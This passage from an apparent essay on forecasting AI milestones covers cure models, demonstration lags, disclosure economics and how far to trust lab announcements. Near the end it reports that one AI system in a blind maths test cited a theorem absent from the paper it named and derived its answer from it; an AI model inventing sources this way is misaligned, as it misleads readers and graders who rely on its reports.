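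Over a period this short, the lag matters about as much as q. Adding one year to every lag moves each demonstration forecast down a row, so the 34.5% for 2029 falls to 21.9%. Over several decades, the lag hardly matters, but q still caps the chance of a demonstration, at 60% if q is 0.6.

### Leaving room for "never"

If q is below 0.5, there is no date by which a demonstration is more likely than not, so the forecast has no median. Someone who asks only for a median date will still get one, but it will be either wrong or an answer to a different question.

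Published forecasts tend to leave little probability for "never". Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI system will learn the Atari game in under 30 minutes. In one snapshot, its 61 forecasters had a median of January 2026 and left 0.5% for dates after 2034. In an earlier snapshot of Metaculus' weakly-general question, which also includes that game, 1,531 forecasters left 1.5% for dates after 2200.

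Most of those forecasters seem more likely to have been thinking about the technology than about whether anyone would run the test. They may have had a good reason to assume someone would, since q could be close to one if the cost of a pure software milestone keeps falling until a bored student can afford it. But 0.5% also has to cover everything else that could go wrong by 2034, including the possibility that nobody bothers to run the test under the stated conditions.

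Surveys have a similar problem with feasibility. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to the answers. These are a standard two-parameter shape that always climbs to 100%, so they can't represent a respondent's belief that a task might never become feasible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that such a curve also can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, leaving 10% for later or never, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

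Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match every answer, and they barely changed the survey's overall results. The choice of curve could still matter a lot to anyone who uses a single expert's curve or reads values from its far end.

### Cure models

Statisticians have a name for models in which some cases never have the event. In medicine they are *cure models*, because the first ones estimated what share of cancer patients a treatment had cured. Elsewhere they are often *split-population* models. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, trace them back to work by Boag in 1949 and write the basic version as

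S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here S(t) is the share of patients who have not had the event, such as a relapse, by time t. A share 1 − p is cured and will never have it. The rest will eventually have it, and Sᵤ(t) is the share of that group who have not had it by time t. According to *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, researchers also use these models for the time until a couple conceives and the time until a borrower defaults, since some couples never conceive and most borrowers repay.

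For milestones, p becomes q, the event is a demonstration, and the clock starts on the date the milestone becomes feasible. Milestones are harder to model than patients because a hospital knows the day of a transplant, but nobody records the day on which a robot piano tuner became feasible. An undemonstrated milestone may still be infeasible, may be feasible but not demonstrated until later, or may never be attempted.

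### Why a low q looks like a long lag

Even with known feasible dates, recent data can't easily separate a low q from a long lag. Suppose a forecaster has a list of 100 milestones, all of which became feasible five years ago, and considers two explanations of how many have been demonstrated since:

- *Low q.* Only half will ever be demonstrated. Each year, 30% of those still waiting get their turn.
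- *Long lag.* All 100 will be demonstrated eventually, but the yearly chance falls as interest fades, from 15% in the first year to 7% in the fifth. The share demonstrated after t years is 1 − 1/√(1 + t/2.6).

| Years since feasible | Demonstrated if q is low | Demonstrated if the lag is long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 33 | 32 |
| 5 | 42 | 42 |
| 10 | 49 | 55 |
| 20 | 50 | 66 |
| 50 | 50 | 78 |

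In the first five years, the two explanations' predictions never differ by more than one milestone in 100, and chance alone would produce bigger differences. After 20 years, the predictions differ by 16 milestones in 100.

Medical statisticians deal with this by asking whether *follow-up* was long enough, meaning that the study continued past the time by which every uncured patient would have had the event. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give an example from a leukaemia trial with 261 patients in one arm. The last death, relapse or treatment failure came after 4.6 years, the longest observation lasted 7.3 years, and the curve levelled off with about a third of patients event-free. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling and gave no indication that about a third of patients were cured.

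One test in the tutorial divides the estimated share of uncured patients who are still waiting by the share of all patients who are still event-free. The ratio should be below 0.05, and in the leukaemia trial it was 0.006. For the 100 milestones, even if the low-q explanation is exactly right, the ratio is 0.29 after five years and takes a little over ten years to fall below 0.05.

Estimating q takes ten years of data, and q has probably changed in that time. Demonstrating a milestone that became feasible in 2014 required somebody to build a special program, whereas many of today's milestones only require somebody to type a request into a general model.

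If a forecaster uses data from too short a period anyway, the usual error is to set q too low. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), short follow-up can inflate the cured share, because patients who haven't relapsed yet are counted as cured. The equivalent mistake is to see that 58 of 100 neglected milestones are still undemonstrated and set q at 0.42.

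#### Quiet periods

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the "never" group exists. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 cases in which everybody eventually has the event, so the true "never" share is zero. The events come in waves, with almost none around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When they stopped observing between times 2 and 3, during a lull, the data passed the standard tests and a cure model estimated that about 55% would never have the event. When they stopped between times 6 and 7, the data passed again and the estimate was 25%.

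They admit that their curve looks contrived. It looks fairly realistic for AI milestones, because demonstrations also come in waves, when a sponsor appears or a new model comes out. A forecaster who had used the previous few years to estimate q for historical ciphers in August 2026 would have concluded that nobody would ever solve most of them, but AI solved most of Tomokiyo's list within the next two months.

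Putter and Andersen prefer to drop the idea of "never" and model what happens to the patient. In one of their datasets, 154 of 1,406 transplant patients relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model suggested that older patients were, if anything, more likely to be cured. The more plausible explanation is that they were more likely to die of something else before relapsing.

Milestones also have other ways to end. A contest can close, as the Loebner Prize did, or a sponsor can replace the test with a harder one, as happened to ARC-AGI-1. If somebody demonstrates a neglected milestone with a 10% chance each year, and it drops out of sight for good with a 5% chance each year, then

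q = 10% / (10% + 5%) = 67%

This version lets a forecaster check both rates against observed events, but it treats them as constant, even though the first should rise as costs fall.

### Evidence from outside the data

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues tell statisticians to ask doctors whether a cure is plausible before running any test. A forecaster can likewise look for a specific reason the demonstration would never happen. For the piano robot, the fixed costs of a public test might exceed what anyone will ever pay. For the two-hour Turing test, companies may not want to be known for a model that denies being an AI. If the only obstacle is the price of computing, the cost-decline formula gives a finite lag, and q should be high.

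Older groups of milestones can supply the long follow-up that recent ones lack. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* similarly combines several sets of data on advanced melanoma patients to estimate how many are long-term survivors. The RSA challenge numbers are a good older group for AI forecasters to use. The list dates from 1991, and the computation needed to factor each number is fairly predictable, so the date when factoring it becomes feasible is unusually easy to estimate. But the numbers all pose the same kind of task, which limits what forecasters can learn from them about robots or games.

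Comparing milestones that have a prize with similar ones that don't may help when q itself can't be estimated. *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013) proves that, in a related type of cure model, data with short follow-up can still be used to estimate how much a factor changes the chance of a cure, but not the chance itself. The proof requires that the factors affecting *whether* the event happens are different from those affecting *when*. A prize affects both, so the comparison would be suggestive at best.

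The easiest way to estimate q and the lag is to ask a forecaster, which may now be an AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But q and the lag are both conditional on the milestone being feasible, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. An AI forecaster's estimate of q is useful as a second opinion, especially to someone who would otherwise guess.

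### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats the feasible date, the lag and q as separate, and each milestone as separate from the others. Neither assumption is quite true, and the errors they cause go in different directions.

#### Labs try what they expect to succeed at

A lab attempts a milestone when the probability of success times the reward exceeds the cost (p × R > C), so it is more likely to attempt milestones that look easy. If the piano robot becomes feasible in 2027, that is probably because robot hands improved faster than expected, and an attempt would then look cheap and likely to succeed. If it only just becomes feasible in 2029, fewer labs would risk an attempt.

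Suppose q is 0.8 if the robot becomes feasible in 2027, 0.54 if in 2028 and 0.3 if in 2029. The average q, weighted by the chance of each year, is still 0.6, but the chance of a demonstration by the end of 2029 rises from 34.5% to 37.1%. Using one average q therefore makes near-term forecasts slightly too low. It also makes later gains too large, because q is lower for the late cases than the formula assumes.

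A more serious error is to estimate q from a list of milestones that labs chose. Companies like to advertise those milestones, so the resulting q will be much too high for the ones they ignore.

Guessing at labs' motives can also make a forecast too low. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. Many respondents had expected labs to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out attacks. Some had also failed to extend the trend, so this guess about motives explains only part of the error.

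#### Attempts create the capability

The formula treats the feasible date as fixed before anyone decides whether to try, but people who work on a milestone for several years bring that date forward. The survey's definition of feasibility allows a lab up to a year of work, so the error comes only from work beyond that, such as better motors that suppliers develop because racing teams keep buying them.

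In the piano example, suppose that a prize raises q to 0.95 and also leads to work that moves the 2028 and 2029 feasible dates a year earlier. The chance of a demonstration by the end of 2029 is then about 64%, or a little more if some later dates move into 2029, compared with 54.6% when the prize changes only q. A forecast that counts only a prize's effect on q is therefore too low. Applying the trend from a field that companies fund heavily to one that nobody works on causes the opposite error, because it makes the feasible date too early.

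#### One arrival moves many milestones

A single sponsor or cheap model can produce many demonstrations at once. GPT-6 Astra decoded the letter to Napoleon's general, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model also finished the game, using $571 in tokens. Someone with $571 could have paid for the run, and OpenAI did not have to build a Portal program.

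This badly distorts forecasts for a list of milestones, though it doesn't bias the forecast for any one of them. The columns below compare two cases in which ten milestones each have a 34.5% chance of a demonstration by the end of 2029. In the first, the milestones are independent. In the second, there is a 30% chance that a suitable model or sponsor arrives and raises every milestone's chance to 80%. Otherwise each has a 15% chance, so the average is still 34.5%.

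| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 1.5% | 14% |
| Eight or more of the ten | 0.4% | 20% |

Someone who assumes the milestones are independent will be far too confident that three or four will be reached, and too slow to revise their forecasts for the others when the first is reached.

#### Composite milestones need one system

The Metaculus question on weak AGI requires a single system to pass all of its tests, so a forecaster can't combine passes from different systems. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises a discussion on X in which people did combine them. They credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

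Suppose each of four tests has an 85% chance that some system passes it in public by the end of 2029. The chance that all four are passed by then is 52% if the tests are independent and 85% if they are always passed together. The forecast is that figure multiplied by the chance that somebody enters one system in all four tests in time. If that chance is 50%, the forecast is between 26% and 43%. Judging each test separately therefore makes the forecast too high and its date too early, although the error should shrink as one general model becomes able to pass more of the tests.

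### Working backwards from a market price

A forecaster who has estimates of q and the lag can invert the formula to convert the price of a prediction market on the demonstration into a feasibility forecast.

Suppose a market on the piano robot gives 9% by the end of 2027, 21.9% by the end of 2028 and 34.5% by the end of 2029. The yearly differences are 9%, 12.9% and 12.6%. Only a robot that becomes feasible in 2027 and has no lag can be demonstrated in 2027, so the chance for that year is

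P(feasible in 2027) = 9% / (0.6 × 50%) = 30%

A robot demonstrated in 2028 became feasible either in 2028, with no lag, or in 2027, with a one-year lag. Dividing 12.9% by q gives 21.5%. Robots that became feasible in 2027 account for 30% × 30% = 9 percentage points of that. Dividing the remaining 12.5% by the 50% chance of no lag gives a 25% chance of feasibility in 2028. The same steps give 15% for 2029, so the calculation recovers the original feasibility forecast.

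Real market prices are too rough to support a year-by-year breakdown. If the first price were 11% instead of 9%, the result for 2027 would rise to 37% and the result for 2028 would fall to 14%, but the three-year total would stay at 70%. Reporting only the total is safer.

The total is very sensitive to q. It becomes 84% if q is 0.5 and 105%, which is impossible, if q is 0.4. A total above 100% is useful because it means that q is higher or the lag is shorter than the forecaster thought, or that the price is too high.

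Even without an estimate of q, the market price gives a lower bound on the chance of feasibility, because a demonstrated milestone must have been feasible. This assumes that the price is a fair estimate and that the market resolves correctly. Suppose the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had stood at 30%. A reader who thought there was a 40% chance that somebody would combine the parts and test them in time, if the milestone was feasible, should have inferred a 75% chance of feasibility. A trader who bet against it because of the single-system rule could have accepted the 75% and thought only that the 40% was too high.

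#### When the price is nearly the answer

The conversion makes little difference when a milestone has a standing prize and someone who checks the results. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* concerns the video games that the ARC Prize adopted for 2026. In June 2026 its play-money prices were 15% for a result before July, 52% before January 2027 and 91% before January 2029. Labs like to announce ARC scores and the organisers publish a verified leaderboard, so q should be close to one and the lag should be no more than a few months.

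The prices support this. With q at 0.6, the 91% would imply an impossible 152% chance of feasibility. With q at 0.98 and no lag, the 52% for January 2027 implies a 53% chance of feasibility, so reading the price directly would have been good enough.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on 3 September 2026, in a run that cost $26,000. The market had given a 37% chance to the second half of 2026. The market's resolution criteria were also a problem, because the organisers made the scoring more generous after the market opened, and its writer decided to follow the new rules.

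Some markets already contain a feasibility forecast, such as *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?*, which can fall back on its writer's own estimate. Ignoring the chance of a negative result, its price should be

price = P(shown) + P(not shown) × expected estimate

If the price is 60% and the chance of a public result is 20%, traders expect the question writer to settle on 50% when there is no public result. This calculation doesn't require q or the lag.

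### Checking somebody else's forecast

These questions should take about ten minutes for most published forecasts:

1. Is the forecast for feasibility, a demonstration or deployment, and do its resolution criteria match?
2. How much probability is left for "never"? If the forecaster thinks that q is below 0.5 and still gives a median date for the demonstration, something is wrong.
3. Does the forecast give at least two points? Adamczewski recommends this for survey results, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for full automation, because a single median hides how wide the range is.
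4. Do the forecaster's own inputs reproduce the headline number when put through the formula for one date?
5. Where did q come from? A list of milestones that labs chose to attempt makes it too high. Counting everything still undemonstrated as "never" makes it too low.
6. Would the forecast change if somebody offered $10 million tomorrow? If the forecaster says no, either the milestone already has plenty of backers or the number is really about feasibility.
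7. If the milestone has several parts, who would enter one system in all of them?
8. If the forecast covers a list, does it allow for one new model or sponsor to bring about half of the list in a month?

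## What to infer from silence and from announcements

If nobody has demonstrated a piano-tuning robot by the end of 2029, a forecaster who had given a 70% chance that one would be feasible by then should lower that figure. The size of the reduction depends on d, the probability that somebody would already have demonstrated the robot if it were feasible.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives

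P(feasible, given no demonstration) = P(F) × (1 − d) / (1 − P(F) × d)

where P(F) is the chance of feasibility before taking the silence into account. The numerator is the chance that the milestone is feasible but nobody has shown it. The denominator is the chance that nobody has shown it for any reason. The table applies the formula to 1,000 milestones that each have a 70% chance of being feasible.

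| d | Demonstrated | Feasible, not demonstrated | Not feasible | Chance of feasibility, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 665 | 35 | 300 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 70 | 630 | 300 | 68% |

For the top score on a famous benchmark, d might be 0.95, because labs announce good results within weeks. Silence then nearly rules the milestone out. For Angry Birds, d might be 0.1, so silence would provide almost no evidence.

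In a dated forecast, d is the chance of a demonstration by the date divided by the chance of feasibility by that date. The piano robot had a 70% chance of being feasible by the end of 2029 and a 34.5% chance of having been demonstrated by then, so d is 34.5 / 70, or 0.49, and silence would lower the 70% to 54%. With the large prize, the chance of a demonstration was 54.6%, so d is 0.78 and silence would lower the 70% to 34%.

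Forecasters can easily count the same silence twice. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 70% probability that a milestone is feasible, and d is the probability that a feasible milestone would have been publicly demonstrated by now. With d at 0.5, silence lowers the 70% to 54%. If another quiet year raises d to 0.6 and the technology hasn't changed, the forecaster should apply 0.6 to the original 70%, which gives 48%. Applying it to the 54% gives 32%, which is too low because the 54% already accounts for the earlier years of silence.

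A forecaster who is unsure about d should average the possible values before using the formula. If d is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.1, the average is 0.525 and the answer is 53%. Averaging the two answers in the table instead gives 39%, which is wrong because it ignores that the silence is also evidence that d is low.

### When silence means bad news

Economists have studied the same problem in companies deciding whether to reveal their prospects to investors. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if showing good news is free and outsiders can check it, everyone with good news will show it, so outsiders can infer bad news from silence.

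Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest, so everyone above 2.9 does better by revealing. Once they do, the average of the silent students drops to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to reveal too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing.

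AI labs come close to these conditions on popular benchmarks. Outsiders expect a lab to have run the usual tests on a new model, the tests cost little compared with training, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. If a lab publishes scores on nine of the usual ten tests, readers can reasonably assume the model did badly on the tenth.

#### When showing is costly

Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that unravelling stops if disclosure has a cost. Suppose that revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. In Smith's version of the model, students below 2.6 then stay silent, and the employer assumes they have 2.3. A student with exactly 2.6 would gain 0.3 by revealing it, which just covers the cost. If the cost rises to a full point, nobody gains by revealing a grade. The employer assumes 3.0 when everyone is silent, so even a student with 4.0 would gain only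 one point, which the cost would cancel.

Most neglected milestones resemble that last case. A public Angry Birds match might take an engineer only a week to arrange, but even the best possible result would be worth less to a lab than that week of work. Labs therefore behave the same way whether they have a perfect program or none at all, and d is close to zero.

An announcement can also hurt a company through its rivals' response. Smith distinguishes news that makes competitors produce less, such as a breakthrough that only one company can use, from news that makes them produce more, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. A company has good reason to announce the first kind and keep quiet about the second. A lab that announces it has solved a hard problem releases both kinds, since the result shows that its model is strong and that the problem can be solved. A rumour led OpenAI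 to pursue the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows how quickly rivals can act on evidence that a problem can be solved.

#### When outsiders do not know whether there is anything to show

Ronald Dye (1985) considered people who have nothing to reveal and can't prove it. Suppose 20% of students have lost their transcripts. Students with poor grades can pretend they have too, and in Smith's version of this model, everyone with grades below about 2.62 does so. The employer can't assume that a silent student has the worst grades, because many silent students really have lost their transcripts.

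Outsiders rarely know whether a lab has tried to reach a neglected milestone. If a robotics company spends $5 million trying to build a robot piano tuner, fails, and doesn't announce it, outsiders can't tell it from companies that never tried. A forecaster who has found no failed attempts should therefore lower P(F) a little to account for unpublished ones.

These models are a rough guide at best. Smith points out that real managers reveal bad news more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. AI labs may do the same, especially when outsiders are likely to discover the bad news anyway.

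### Why labs withhold results they have

Labs sometimes keep quiet about results that would bring them enormous publicity.

#### Security

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

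This milestone is privately achieved rather than demonstrated, because outsiders can't examine the attacks. But they can see that both companies are responding by moving their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Moving that early is expensive, so the companies probably wouldn't do it just to support a false claim.

A forecaster who judged d for this milestone by fame alone would have put it close to one and taken the preceding months of silence as strong evidence that AI could not reach the milestone. Recent experience would have supported that estimate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made attacks on a signature scheme and on weakened AES public in July, because they did not affect any system in use. So d can be high for a harmless version of a milestone and low for the dangerous one.

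The two companies' silence is also weaker evidence than two independent silences would be. If each lab had a 50% chance of announcing a feasible result, independently of the other, the probability of at least one announcement, d, would be 0.75, and silence would lower a 70% estimate of feasibility to 37%. If both follow the same government's advice, and so announce or stay silent together, d is only 0.5 and silence lowers the estimate to 54%.

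Secrecy also affects pilots in cryptography and cybersecurity, where an outsider's pilot may fail because of a model's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially planned to limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

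#### Safety

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

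Internal models raise P(F) because they count towards feasibility. Their effect on d depends on the milestone. A lab can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. For results like that, d remains high.

If labs keep their best models internal, the chance that a feasible but neglected milestone is demonstrated (d) should fall a lot. Hobbyists with access to a public model often provide these demonstrations, as they did with the historical ciphers, and a lab's own staff are unlikely to spend time on an old letter or a catapult game. Suppose a forecaster learns that the best models will stay internal, and so raises the probability that the milestone is feasible, P(F), from 70% to 85% and lowers d from 0.5 to 0.2. If nobody has announced a demonstration, the probability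 that the milestone is feasible then rises from 54% to 82%.

#### Legal exposure

One milestone in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was producing a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible within ten years. A company whose model passed a public listening test would give the artist's lawyers evidence to use against it, so the absence of such a test is weak evidence about how good music models are.

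#### What disclosure laws could change

A legal duty to disclose could raise d, depending on who receives the information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous capability long before the public does. A forecaster's d rises only if the officials publish what they learn or can be expected to react visibly.

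Medicine has a stronger rule, since US law requires companies to register many clinical trials at the start and to post the results later, even if the drug fails. A similar register of serious attempts at AI milestones would deal with Dye's problem, because outsiders would know who had tried. If the register raised d from 0.3 to 0.8, silence would lower a 70% estimate to 32% instead of 62%.

A duty to report dangerous capabilities can also give labs a reason not to look for them, unless the law requires testing too. Legislatures are unlikely to require reports on how well AI plays Angry Birds, so these laws would help least with the most neglected milestones.

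### Claims that come too early

Labs that want publicity can also announce a milestone before they have reached it. In October 2025, several OpenAI staff posted about GPT-5's work on Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and that all had been open for decades.

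Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder blames the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out a proof or finding an existing one.

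OpenAI's researchers gave a more careful account a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They credited the model with finding published solutions to ten problems, finding published partial progress on ten others, and correcting a misprint in one more.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first recognised case of an AI system solving an open Erdős problem by itself, which came less than three months after Weil's post. The retraction therefore did not mean that AI was far from solving one. A false announcement shows that a milestone has not been demonstrated, but the milestone may still be feasible or close to it, because people tend to exaggerate results that are nearly good enough.

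#### Robot videos

A video can mislead even if everything in it happened. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, a task similar to the laundry milestone in the 2016 survey. An operator's hand was visible at the edge of the picture, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. In 2016 Tesla had released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. Ashok Elluswamy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, testified that the team had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs.

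A demonstration by a remotely operated robot still shows what the hardware can do. If a person tuned a piano through a robot arm, a video would show whether the arm can turn the pins accurately enough, but not whether software could control it. The forecaster should update on the skill shown in the video, not on the whole milestone.

Choosing the best take is harder to detect. A robot that succeeds once in ten tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A company that films all 20 will therefore probably get a genuine, uncut video of a success, even though the robot usually fails.

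### How far to trust an announcement

To allow for false claims, let f be the *false-announcement rate*, the chance that somebody would have announced the milestone by now if nobody had really demonstrated it. Then

P(genuine, given an announcement) = P(F)d / (P(F)d + (1 − P(F)d) × f)

Suppose a company announces an Angry Birds champion. With P(F) at 70% and d at 0.1, the chance of a genuine demonstration by now was 7%. With f at 5%, the chance of a false announcement was 93% × 5%, or 4.65%. The chance that the announcement is genuine is therefore 7 / (7 + 4.65), or about 60%.

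The chance that the milestone is *feasible* is higher, at 87%, because some false announcements are about milestones a strong lab could reach if it tried. This assumes that false announcements are equally likely whether or not the milestone is feasible. Under this assumption, the formula for silence doesn't change.

With the same f but a d of 0.95, the announcement would be 98% likely to be genuine. An announcement about a neglected milestone therefore deserves more suspicion than an equally convincing one about a famous milestone, because genuine demonstrations of neglected milestones are rarer. Neglected milestones also tend to lack somebody like Bloom, who noticed the error at once and knew the subject well enough to explain it, so a false claim about a catapult game could survive for years.

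#### How often careful claims fail

Past claims give some idea of the share that turn out to be wrong. When a new announcement comes from similar people using similar checks, forecasters can use that share instead of doing the calculation, though it isn't the same as f.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried its internal model on First Proof, ten research problems set by mathematicians who had not yet published their solutions. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the answers had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American. Within a week, after experts had examined the answers, OpenAI withdrew one of the six (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), so at least a sixth of a fairly cautious list was wrong. OpenAI also disclosed that people had chosen some of the answers as the best of several attempts.

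*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, run in December 2025, in which a Google DeepMind research agent attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open. An automatic checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 matched solutions already in print, which left five that seemed new.

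Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. If they had announced all nine, four of those claims would have been wrong, even though specialists had already checked the mathematics. The extra checking took until late January, and other people published solutions to some of the same problems in the meantime. A lab that cares about being first therefore has a reason to skip the extra checking.

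#### Checks that lower the rate

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer has checked | Gaps in the argument | A misstated problem, or a result already in print |
| A literature search by specialists | Results already in print | Old results under unfamiliar names |
| Code that anyone can run | Results that nobody else can repeat | Little, if the run is cheap and the target is the right one |
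| A test that outsiders run | Chosen examples and hidden human help | Questions that the model saw in training |

Some claims are much easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares the two attacks from July. The attack on the signature scheme runs in a few hours against a weaker version, so anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures. The attack on AES speeds up a calculation that would still take too long for anyone to finish. A formal proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing.

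The solution to Erdős problem 728 had a computer-checked proof, and a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI was credited with solving searched for one and found nothing. OpenAI took similar care with its next big claim about an old problem. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the company published the result with supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, a known critic. A critic's support is stronger evidence than a friendly expert's because the critic would have been glad to point out a mistake.

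The strictest check is to have someone outside the lab run the test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on servers they controlled, with no human help during the run. Two or three specialists graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the team published the answers and logs. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed.

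On one of the other three, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it named, and easily derived the answer from it. All three referees noticed, but a journalist or an investor probably would not have.

That round needed about 30 expert referees, some of whom travelled to Harvard for a two-day meeting. Nobody will arrange this for a neglected milestone, and a question that required it would push d even closer to zero. For Angry Birds, a live broadcast would probably be enough, if an outsider supplied 20 new levels at the start and every attempt counted.
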